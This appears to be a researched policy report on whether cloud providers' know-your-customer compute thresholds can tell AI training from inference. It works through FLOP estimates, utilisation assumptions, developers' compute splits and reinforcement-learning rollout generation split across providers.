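# Separating training from inference in a cloud customer's compute total

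## What a cloud customer's compute total measures

A cloud customer's compute total is all the computing that a cloud provider attributes to that customer over a period. Many companies that build or run artificial intelligence (AI) models rent their hardware, mostly accelerators. These are chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's H100 graphics processor (GPU) or Google's TPU. Providers usually bill by the accelerator-hour, which is one accelerator allocated to one customer for one hour, whether it is busy or idle. A provider can state the total in accelerator-hours or convert it into floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that a chip performs.

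A customer's compute total matters for AI policy because some proposals would require cloud providers to check who their customers are, and to check more thoroughly as a customer's compute use grows. A customer can reach a large total by training models, which means creating or altering them, or by running existing models, which is called inference. An invoice for accelerator-hours looks the same in both cases.

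### Why proposals tie customer checks to compute

US know-your-customer rules require banks to identify account holders, find out who ultimately owns a client company, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government place similar duties on firms that rent out large amounts of AI computing. The scheme was meant to show the government who was developing the most capable models, and to close a gap in export controls, which restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but not their remote use.

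A regulator could in principle monitor data, algorithms or finished models instead of computing power. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, summarises the usual case for computing power: large training runs need physical infrastructure that uses a lot of electricity, governments can deny people access to advanced chips, and FLOP are a measurable, if rough, proxy for what a model can do. Egan and Heim add that providers already record chip-hours for billing, so a scheme built on chip-hours does not require anyone to read a customer's code or data.

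Under the scheme, the government sets a threshold in total FLOP, initially at about the level used to train the leading models of 2023, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. The provider converts each customer's chip-hours into FLOP and keeps a running total, with warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. If the customer reaches the threshold without completing the required checks, the provider cuts off access. The checks could include proof of incorporation, the names of directors and beneficial owners, a general description of what the computing is for, and a comparison against government lists of restricted parties.

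Egan and Heim also suggested combining this with the lighter identity checks that the US government was then planning for all cloud infrastructure customers. Every customer would have to pass a basic check, and only those above the threshold would face full due diligence. This would create due diligence tiers, which are groups of customers, defined here by compute, who must all pass the same level of checking.

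Egan and Heim concede that their design misses some small specialised models that already raise concerns about biochemical weapons, because the developers would stay far below any threshold of this kind. They accepted that gap to keep the burden on a handful of well-funded customers. They expected most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it, with few borderline cases. That was a reasonable guess about training, where budgets differ by orders of magnitude. It is less reliable for a company that runs a model for the public, because its compute use grows with its number of users and can settle anywhere in between.

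The chip-hours Egan and Heim propose to count include inference, even though their paper is about developing models and puts inference outside its scope. They acknowledge that a provider cannot always tell what a customer is using its chips for.

### Training and inference, step by step

A language model consists largely of numbers called parameters or weights, often hundreds of billions of them. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training is computation that changes the weights by repeating a cycle of three steps.

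1. In the forward pass, the chips feed a batch of text through the model's layers, and the model produces a prediction of each next token.
2. In the backward pass, the software measures how far the predictions missed the actual text and works back through the layers, calculating for each weight how a small change would affect the error.
3. In the optimizer update, the software adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

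Inference is running a model without changing its weights, so it needs only forward passes. A language model runs in two stages. First, the chips process the prompt, and they can process its tokens in parallel because the whole prompt is available from the start. Then the model generates its answer one token at a time. Each forward pass produces probabilities for the next token, and the software picks a token and appends it to the text before the next pass.

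The second stage uses the hardware inefficiently because the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory for every new token, and its arithmetic units are idle for much of that time. Operators reduce the waste by generating answers for many users in the same pass.

Serving is the part of inference that answers users or customers. Developers also run models for their own purposes, such as testing them or producing rollouts, which are outputs that a model generates during reinforcement learning so that software can score them and the model can learn from them. A cloud customer may therefore do a great deal of inference without having any users.

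### Six operations and two

A common rule of thumb is that training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token and inference takes 2. The forward pass takes 2 because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition for every token. The backward pass in training adds about 4 more, because it has to calculate how the error depends on each layer's inputs as well as on its weights. The optimizer update adds very little per token, because it happens once per batch and a batch in large-scale training can hold millions of tokens.

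For a model with *N* parameters this gives:

- training on *D* tokens: about 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP
- inference on *D* tokens: about 2 × *N* × *D* FLOP

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, so it takes about 2.4 trillion FLOP per token in training and 0.8 trillion per token it reads or writes afterwards. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, compared the training rule with a more detailed calculation for this model. The rule gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%.

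The agreement is close partly because Meta trained the model mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens. The rule leaves out attention, the part of the calculation that relates each token to the others in the text, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. Erben and colleagues recommend finer formulas when training is mainly on sequences above 100,000 tokens. The omission also makes the factor of 2 for inference too low when a model processes very long documents.

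Other errors make the estimate too high. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so *N* has to count only those active parameters; using the full parameter count can inflate the estimate several times over. If a developer freezes some weights and trains the rest, each frozen weight takes about 4 FLOP per token instead of 6. Models that store their weights in extremely few bits can replace most multiplications with simpler operations. For one such design, Erben and colleagues suggest that the coefficient could drop from 6 to 0.16, though they derive that figure from energy savings rather than a count of operations.

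None of this helps a cloud provider much by itself. *N* and *D* are usually trade secrets, and the provider sees neither.

### From rented chips to a total

What a provider does see is hardware and time. It can estimate a total from those:

**total FLOP = accelerators × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds**

Utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that the workload achieves. The provider's records show the number and type of chips and the length of the rental, and Nvidia's data sheets list the peak speed, but the bill does not show utilisation. Erben and colleagues put it between 20% and 60% for language model training, so an estimate that assumes 40% could be too high by a factor of two or too low by a third, even if the other figures are correct.

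A chip's peak speed also depends on the number format. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic roughly doubles the peak, so a provider that does not know which format a customer uses has to guess which peak speed applies.

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) call this kind of estimate compute accounting and distinguish two versions. A theoretical estimate multiplies the rented hardware's peak speed by the rental time and an assumed utilisation, and needs only billing data. An empirical estimate uses measurements from the machines, such as how busy the chips' cores were. Both yield a total that may cover many jobs. The customer could have used the same accelerators for one large training run, several small ones, or no training at all.

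For that reason Heim and colleagues treat the total as an upper bound on any single workload. If the estimate is sound, a customer whose total stays below the threshold cannot have trained a model above it with that provider, although it may have used other providers. A total above the threshold is much weaker evidence that the customer trained such a model. Even a customer that only develops models uses part of its compute for trial runs, and Egan and Heim estimate that total use could be two to four times the compute of the training run itself. At the upper end of that range, a developer could use 10²⁶ FLOP in total to produce a model whose training run took only 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

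### Two customers with the same total

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, at which a now-defunct 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs. An H100 has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation it performs about 3.96 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or 70 million chip-hours. A customer that wants to finish in 90 days needs about 32,500 chips.

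The number of chips depends heavily on the assumed utilisation and peak speed. At 20% utilisation the customer would need 65,000 chips, and at 60% fewer than 22,000. Heim and colleagues estimate that the same number of operations would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. With the peak speed used here, the formula gives about 38,000, so their figure implies a much lower peak speed, roughly 6.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. If a regulator set a threshold in FLOP and left the conversion to providers, their results could differ by this much.

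Suppose a second company rents 32,500 H100s for the same 90 days but trains nothing and instead serves a finished model to the public. The table compares the two companies, assuming that both models are the size of Llama 3.1 405B and, for illustration, that serving achieves only 10% utilisation.

| | Customer that trains | Customer that serves |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator-hours | 70 million | 70 million |
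| Utilisation | 40% | 10% |
| FLOP performed | 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Tokens processed | 41 trillion | 31 trillion |
| FLOP recorded if the provider assumes 40% for everyone | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |

A provider working from invoices would send both customers the 50% warning on day 45 and the 80% warning on day 72, and full due diligence would be required for both on day 90. For the serving company, the recorded total is four times too high. A provider that measured utilisation could correct that, but it still wouldn't know what the operations were for. A serving company that batched its requests to reach 40% utilisation would perform 10²⁶ FLOP without training anything.

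The difference grows over time. Erben and colleagues report that large training runs usually last two to four months and think it unlikely that any will exceed a year, whereas serving has no natural end. A company that kept 10,000 H100s running for its users would, on the 40% assumption, pass 10²⁶ operations after about 290 days without adding a chip. Whether the company counts as a large customer therefore depends on when the provider resets the count.

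Egan and Heim thought that the type of cluster and the way its chips are networked would give providers a starting point for telling the two customers apart, since customers specify both when they order. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, list workload classification as an unsolved problem. Yet many proposals for regulating compute implicitly assume that someone can reliably identify training, as *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out.

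Whether the provider needs to tell training from inference depends on what the checks are for. If they exist to find developers of powerful new models, flagging the serving company is a false alarm that burdens both sides. But Heim and colleagues note that the compute used for inference tracks how many copies of a model are running and how fast they work, which matters if the model could cause harm. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes current compute governance as governance of training and argues that training thresholds are not enough without rules for inference. On that view, the serving company's 70 million accelerator-hours may be a good reason to check who it is.

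## How much compute goes to serving and how much to development

In the example above, one customer only trained and the other only served. Most large AI developers do both, so a provider that wanted to discount serving would need to know roughly how a customer divides its compute. At the developers with usable figures, about half or more has gone to development compute, which is all the compute a company uses to make models: experiments, synthetic data, rollouts and the final training runs for released models. People often assume that serving takes most of the compute, because a company trains a model once and then runs it for months. That is true of companies that run models without building any.

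### Developers with many users

OpenAI comes closest to splitting its compute evenly between development and serving. The shares were roughly equal in 2025, after development took the larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, based this on reported figures, not on measurements of the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so customer checks at their cloud providers would cover nearly all of their compute. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab mostly use chips that their parent companies own, so checks on cloud customers would largely miss their compute.

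OpenAI's even split probably leaves out the computing Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that including it would raise OpenAI's total by around 25%, or 50% at most. If half of OpenAI's own total is serving, adding 25% brings the serving share to 60%, and adding 50% brings it to 67%. Serving may therefore take most of the computing done with OpenAI's models, even if it isn't most of what cloud providers record under OpenAI's name.

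Anthropic has spent more on development than on serving. Epoch AI compared Anthropic's 2025 spending with that of two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The shares in the last column are calculated from Epoch AI's figures.

| | Revenue | Development compute | Serving compute | Development share of compute spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
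| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $53 million | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $27 million | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Epoch AI took its figures for MiniMax and Z.ai from the detailed accounts both companies had to publish before selling shares to the public in January 2026. For Anthropic, it relied on the technology news site The Information, which reported that the company spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025. Epoch AI treated this as all of Anthropic's development compute.

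Epoch AI derived the serving figure from revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, both given by The Information. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, so those costs came to 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. Epoch AI assumed that all of this paid for inference, but some may have paid for other things. The revenue figure was also a projection, made shortly before the end of the year, and Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates "somewhat speculative". A gross margin of 30% would lower the development share to 57%, and a margin of 50% would raise it to 65%.

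Anthropic's accounts have since provided a partial check. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), which drew on the prospectus for the company's planned stock market listing, Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025. That is about 8% more than the $6.8 billion total of Epoch AI's two figures. Development took 56% of Anthropic's total if the whole difference was serving, and 63% if it was all development.

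Anthropic's prospectus, filed publicly in October 2026, also covers the first half of that year, when the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), no more than 27% of this went to serving paying customers, down from 44% a year earlier. Free access to Claude may have cost up to another $640 million, which would bring the serving share to about 34%. The remaining 66% or more went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

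Serving's share fell while Anthropic's business grew. In the first half of 2026, revenue was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, but the cost of serving paying customers was only 2.3 times as high, and research and development costs were about five times as high. A shortage of chips may have limited serving, since Anthropic reported that customers wanted more computing than it had available.

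Forecasts of demand are weak evidence of how customers will divide their accelerators between serving and development. Morningstar's *Moats and Monetization in AI* (2026), a report for investors, argues that inference demand is growing faster than training and research costs. Anthropic's revenue fits that claim, but its compute spending moved the other way. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, so some demand would go unmet. Forecasts are especially weak evidence when they come from chip sellers, who benefit from high expectations, or from consultancies that do not publish the underlying usage data.

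Anthropic runs its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and, according to Tom's Hardware, does not disclose how it decides the split behind its 66% figure. That figure includes employees' use of Claude, which is inference and may have nothing to do with building a model. At OpenAI, researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month, according to an October 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A company can therefore have a high development share and still spend much of its compute on inference.

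### Smaller developers

MiniMax and Z.ai spent most of their compute budgets on development, mainly because they had little revenue and so little to serve. Z.ai spent almost seven times its revenue on development compute. The full amount was probably higher, because this figure covers fees to outside providers but not hardware that Z.ai owns or leases.

The split between serving and development can decide which due diligence tier a smaller developer falls into, but it makes no difference for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s (range 1.3 to 2.2 million) at the end of 2025. At the 40% utilisation assumed in the earlier example, that many chips would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in less than two days, and the half used for development would take less than four.

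MiniMax is much closer to 10²⁶ FLOP. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that the company paid between $1.50 and $3.00 per accelerator-hour. At the midpoint of $2.25, its development spending would have bought 63 million hours in nine months, and its serving spending another 17 million. Since 10²⁶ FLOP took 70 million hours in the earlier example, MiniMax would have passed that mark only if its providers counted serving.

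Whether MiniMax would have exceeded the threshold depends on the price. At $1.50 an hour, its development compute alone would have exceeded it, but at $3.00, development and serving combined would not have. If MiniMax had split its work among several providers, each might have recorded a total well below the threshold.

### Companies that mostly serve

Some companies rent accelerators to run models that others have built. Inference hosts, for example, offer access to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A host that trains nothing uses 100% of its compute for serving, whatever its size. It is much less clear how much of the world's AI computing these companies use.

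Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's operational AI chips at the end of 2025. It did not fully break down the rest, but likely users include smaller language model developers, hosts of open-weight models, and companies with AI systems for images, biology or robotics.

Recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see, also use a lot of computing. Outside estimates suggest they used about half of Meta's AI computing in mid-2025. Meta owns most of the chips involved, but a cloud customer with a similar business could have a large compute total without developing or running a chatbot.

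A company that builds applications on someone else's model, such as a software firm that pays Anthropic for each token, rents no accelerators for that work, so the work adds nothing to the company's own compute total. Grandhi (2026), in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test*, reports that nearly 12,000 customers each spend more than $100,000 a year with Anthropic, and that together they provided 74% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. The compute used to serve their requests counts toward the total of Anthropic or of a cloud company that hosts Claude. An application company becomes a large compute customer only when it rents chips and runs a model itself.

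### The share that goes to final training runs

Even if a provider could remove all serving from a customer's total, the remainder would be a poor guide to the largest model the customer had trained, because most development compute goes to other things. Companies run experiments at different scales, generate synthetic data, test ideas that fail and train models they never release.

Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' development spending went to final training runs. For MiniMax and Z.ai, they compared a year of development spending from the published accounts with the cost of training the models released in a year-long period that began one quarter later. They used the later period because a company pays for a model some months before releasing it. They estimated the training cost by converting each model's training FLOP into accelerator-hours and multiplying by a rental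 price. For OpenAI, they used an earlier estimate by Epoch AI.

| | Development compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. Denain and Wu regard this as a lower bound, because they removed Hailuo's final runs from the calculation but could not remove the experiments behind them.

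They had expected companies behind the leaders to spend a larger share on final runs, since those companies can learn from others what works and skip some experiments. MiniMax seems to fit that pattern, but Z.ai does not. The data cover only three companies and have wide error margins, so they don't give a provider a reliable ratio for estimating final-run compute from development compute.

The ratios suggest a wider gap than Egan and Heim's estimate of two to four times. These three companies spent 4 to 10 times as much on development as on all their final runs combined, and for any company that released more than one model, the largest single run must have cost less than that combined total.

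MiniMax's final runs would have cost about $32 million, enough for 14 million accelerator-hours at $2.25 each. At 25% utilisation, that comes to about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP across all its released models. A provider using the method in the earlier example could have recorded about 10²⁶ FLOP for MiniMax, around eight times as much.

Egan and Heim's range differs from these ratios partly because they estimated compute, while Denain and Wu measured spending. Failed jobs, debugging and waiting between experiments cost money while the chips do little, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of FLOP than of spending.

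### Why money, hours and FLOP give different shares

Company accounts record money, cloud providers bill for accelerator-hours, and regulators usually set model thresholds in FLOP. A customer's split between serving and development can differ across these three units.

Serving's share of spending can differ from its share of accelerator-hours because customers pay different prices for the same computing. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute rented at short notice. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company as saying that this costs significantly more than comparable compute under its long contracts. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts its total compute and infrastructure spending that quarter at nearly $10 billion, so short-term rental made up about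 half. If short-term compute cost twice as much per hour, it provided only about a third of the hours. Anthropic buys it when customer demand exceeds its capacity, so serving could account for a larger share of its spending than of its accelerator-hours.

An hour on one chip can provide much more compute than an hour on another. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. An hour on one of those TPUs therefore provides about as much compute as 2.5 hours on an H100. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so a plain count of its accelerator-hours would add together hours that represent very different amounts of compute.

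Converting hours to FLOP depends on utilisation. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% both for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and for later training on example answers. The range is lower than usual because they assume H800 chips, which match the H100's peak speed but have slower memory and slower connections between chips.

For reinforcement learning, which consists largely of generating text, they give two different ranges. The main text has 5% to 20%. The appendix has 1% to 10%, as the 10th and 90th percentiles of the distribution in their simulation. Take a customer that divides its accelerator-hours equally between pre-training at 25% utilisation and reinforcement learning:

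| Utilisation in reinforcement learning | Share of hours | Share of FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, top of the main text's range | 50% | 44% |
| 10%, top of the appendix's range | 50% | 29% |
| 5%, bottom of the main text's range | 50% | 17% |
| 1%, bottom of the appendix's range | 50% | 4% |

The same problem affects serving. If Anthropic's serving took 34% of its accelerator-hours and ran at 10% utilisation, while everything else ran at 25%, serving would account for only 17% of its FLOP. But if experiments and reinforcement learning lowered the average for everything else to 10%, serving's share of FLOP would be 34%. A provider that assumes one utilisation figure for all work will estimate 34% in both cases.

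The amount of serving a customer can do with a given number of FLOP also changes over time. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The same computing capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If that continued, a company could serve many more users each year without moving into a higher tier.

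## Inference that is part of training: reinforcement-learning rollouts and synthetic data

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, software scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Generating the answers is inference, but its only purpose is to produce the next update. In most published measurements, generation takes at least half of a run's time. Developers also use inference to write training data and to test new versions of a model. A provider that subtracted all inference from a customer's compute total would therefore subtract much of the compute used to build models.

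### One reinforcement-learning step

Pre-training uses text that already exists. Reinforcement learning needs fresh text for every update, because each update changes the model and makes its earlier answers out of date. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, survey the methods developers use to reduce this cost. A run repeats the same cycle, often hundreds of times:

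1. A control program picks a batch of prompts, such as maths problems or programming tasks.
2. The current model generates several answers to each prompt. These are the rollouts.
3. Software scores the answers, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or by running tests on a program. Where no such check exists, another model can do the scoring.
4. The training software runs forward and backward passes over the answers and adjusts the weights.
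5. The system copies the new weights to the chips that generate answers.

The software generates several answers per prompt so that it can compare them. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), takes each answer's score, subtracts the average for that prompt and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets a value of +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. The update makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, although generating the answers took just as much computing.

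Generation is entirely inference. Scoring is also inference when a model does it, but it usually takes little time. A reward model, which only outputs a score, needs a single forward pass over each finished answer (*Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation*, 2025). *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a report on two Cantonese language models, lists a total scoring time of 0.003 hours over 150 steps. Scoring takes longer when a judge model writes out its reasoning or when software has to run long tests.

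Many systems also run inference just before the update, putting the finished answers through the model once more to calculate how probable each token is under the current weights. This forward pass does not change the weights. Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, found that it took 18 seconds of a 185-second step. The update then runs its own forward pass, which counts as training because the backward pass depends on its results.

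Copying the weights involves almost no arithmetic and takes little time on a fast network. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured 0.019 seconds for 27 gigabytes over NVLink, Nvidia's connection between chips, which was less than 0.2% of the step. Copying can take much longer on a slow network, and in the systems that *When Shards Fly* (2026) examines, all the chips wait until the slowest machine has the new weights.

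### A worked example

Take a step with 512 prompts, 16 answers to each and 8,000 tokens per answer, for a model with 100 billion active parameters. The model generates 8,192 answers, close to the 8,000 that *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* gives as typical for a 32-billion-parameter model. Together they contain 65.5 million tokens. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token for generation and 6 for the update, this gives:

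- generation: 2 × 10¹¹ × 6.55 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP
- update: 6 × 10¹¹ × 6.55 × 10⁷ ≈ 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Generation accounts for 25% of the FLOP. The percentage would be the same for a larger model or batch, as long as the update uses every token exactly once.

Generation's share of the accelerator-hours is much higher because it uses the chips less efficiently. The table assumes H100s, with an illustrative 5% utilisation for generation and 35% for the update.

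| | Generation | Update |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP performed | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 3.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Share of FLOP | 25% | 75% |
| Utilisation | 5% | 35% |
| Accelerator-hours | 74 | 32 |
| Share of accelerator-hours | 70% | 30% |
| FLOP recorded if the provider assumes 40% | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ |

A provider that assumed 40% utilisation for everything would record 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for this step, almost three times what the chips performed. Nearly all of the error would come from generation.

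Generation's 70% share of the accelerator-hours depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. The share would be 37% if generation ran at 20% utilisation and 92% if it ran at 1%. The example also leaves out the extra forward pass before the update, which would add another 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. With that pass included, generation would fall to 20% of the FLOP, but the two kinds of inference, generation and the extra forward pass, would together make up 40%.

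Discarded answers raise generation's share of both FLOP and accelerator-hours, because the developer generates them but does not train on them. If the developer discards half of the answers in the example, generation takes 40% of the FLOP and 82% of the accelerator-hours. If it discards three quarters, the shares are 57% and 90%.

Developers discard answers for several reasons. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect trained an open model with reinforcement learning. Its software removed answers to prompts that the model always solved or always failed. It also removed answers that took so long to generate that more than eight versions of the model had contributed to them.

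Many answers can be wasted. Gholipour and colleagues list a method, MoPPS, that predicts which prompts will be uninformative and skips them. It achieved comparable or better results with 75% to 79% fewer rollouts. Some systems train on old answers again, which lowers the share of compute used for generation.

### Measured shares of generation time

Published studies usually report how long each phase takes, not how many FLOP it needs. When the same chips alternate between generation and training, generation's share of the time equals its share of the accelerator-hours.

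Generation time depends mainly on how many answers the model writes and how long they are. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) found that, above a certain batch size, generation time grows in proportion to the batch. Answers tend to get longer as a model learns to reason. *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which the average answer grew from 1,000 tokens to 10,000 over 320 steps.

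A few very long answers can hold up the whole batch. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports one step in which Llama 3.1 8B finished half of its answers within 10 seconds and 99% within 30 seconds, but took 123 seconds to finish the last one. In the run by He and colleagues, which used 64 GPUs, the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76% of the generation phase. The customer pays for those idle hours too, so the table below counts them as generation.

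| Source | Model and set-up | Generation's share of time |
|---|---|---|
| *CantoneseLLM v2* | 30 billion parameters (3 billion active), first stage | 23% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2* | 8 billion parameters, first stage | 37% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Ordinary answers; long reasoning | 49%; 58% |
| *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* | Qwen2.5-1.5B on four A40 GPUs | At least 50% |
| *EfficientRollout* | Qwen2.5-7B, first 20 steps | 64% on average |
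| Iso and colleagues | Qwen3-8B on 32 GB200 chips, base model; reasoning model | 66%; 72% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2* | 8 billion parameters; 30 billion parameters, second stage | 81%; 87% |
| He and colleagues | 32 billion parameters, answers up to 16,000 tokens, code; maths | 84%; 91% |
| He and colleagues | Answers up to 32,000 tokens or longer | Over 95% |

The two stages of the Cantonese project show how much answer length affects the share of time that goes to generation. In the first stage, updates took 41% of the larger model's time and generation only 23%. In the second stage, the model wrote long reasoning, averaging about 3,700 tokens, with some answers reaching the 16,384-token limit, and generation's share rose to 87%. Gholipour and colleagues also attribute their relatively low generation shares to short answers, and cite earlier studies that found shares of about 70%, 85% and over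 90%.

Most of these figures come from papers that propose ways to speed up generation, so their authors had a reason to test workloads in which generation is slow. *What Broke & Why* found that an update took about as long as the generation before it, which implies a share near 50%. The Cantonese report simply accounts for the cost of building two models, so its authors had no such motive, but its second stage still supports the higher figures. None of the models in the table has more than 32 billion parameters, so the shares at the largest developers could be quite different.

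The measurements roughly fit the 1% to 10% utilisation in Denain and Wu's appendix. If the update runs at 35% utilisation, generation runs at about 12% when its share is 49%, and at about 1% when its share is 91%.

New software can change the share of each training step spent on generation without changing what the model learns. Iso and colleagues used a small draft model to propose several tokens at a time, which the main model checked together. For the reasoning model, this cut generation from 134 to 87 seconds per step, or from 72% to 63% of step time. A provider that used a fixed ratio to separate generation from updates would have to revise it often.

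All of these are shares of reinforcement learning, not of development as a whole. In the Cantonese project, reinforcement learning took 1,697 GPU-hours, or 2,472 including failed attempts, and the other training stages together took 327. But the project started from existing models, so those figures leave out the original pre-training, which normally takes far more compute than any of these stages.

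### Generation on separate machines

Many developers now generate answers on one group of chips and update the weights on another. While the training chips work on one batch, the generating chips produce the next with slightly older weights, so neither group has to wait for the other. *What Broke & Why* puts the saving at 25% to 50% in its set-up, well below the three- to fivefold speed-up that people often claim.

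Separating rollout generation from training also lets a developer use different hardware for each. *RollArt* (2025) describes a system that trains on H800s, which have high arithmetic speed, and generates on H20s, which suit work limited by memory speed. In a FLOP estimate based on peak speed, an hour on an H20 would count for much less than an hour on an H800.

With separate groups, the number of chips in each group determines the split of accelerator-hours, because the customer pays for both groups throughout the run:

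- Prime Intellect used 352 H200s for generation and 128 for updates when it trained INTELLECT-3, so generation took 73% of the accelerator-hours.
- Iso and colleagues tested a system with 12 machines for generation and 4 for updates, or 75%.
- *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Poolside, gives two to three times as many chips for generation as for updates, or 67% to 75%.
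- *OrchestrRL* (2026) describes a test with 40 H800s for generation and 32 for updates, or 56%.

These shares broadly agree with the timings from systems that use the same chips for both jobs. They are also easier for a provider to work out, if it knows which chips belong to which group. The split may stay constant for a whole run, as in the system that *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes.

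The two groups do not have to be in the same building. The main obstacle to separating them is sending new weights to the generating machines, because the answers they send back are much smaller. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 16 gigabytes. Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *AuroraRL*, calculate that sending them takes 1.3 seconds over a fast data-centre network but 128 seconds over a 1-gigabit-per-second link, longer than it takes to generate a batch.

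Ruan and colleagues built a system that sends only the changes to the weights, because only about 1% of the weights change in each step at the numerical precision that the generating machines use. This made the transfer 79 times smaller, or about 0.2 gigabytes. With machines in up to four regions of the world, training ran within 9% of the speed of an ideal system in a single data centre.

Companies already use this approach commercially. The software company Cursor trained its coding model Composer 2 with help from Fireworks AI, which sells inference. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Fireworks ran the generation in clusters in the US and Europe. After each step, the training cluster uploaded the changed weights to cloud storage, and the generation clusters downloaded them without connecting directly to the training cluster.

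Some projects let outsiders contribute machines. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), computers could join or leave during the run. Each one checked a central server to find which step needed answers, generated some and returned them as files. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a similar platform called grail, where one central trainer makes all the weight updates.

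A provider that rented out only the generating machines would see a customer running ordinary inference software. The generating machines for INTELLECT-3 ran standard servers based on vLLM, an open-source program that companies also use to serve users. Prime Intellect added a command for loading new weights. These machines performed no backward passes or optimizer updates.

The provider might still notice two unusual patterns. New weights would arrive throughout the run, about every 25 minutes for INTELLECT-3, though a provider that did not read the customer's data would see only a repeated download. The workload would also be unusually steady, because a control program replaces each finished answer with a new request, whereas a chatbot's traffic varies with the time of day.

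If one provider hosted the generating machines in the worked example and another hosted the training machines, the first would bill 74 accelerator-hours per step and see no training. The second would see every weight update but bill only 32. Neither could work out the size of the whole run from its own records.

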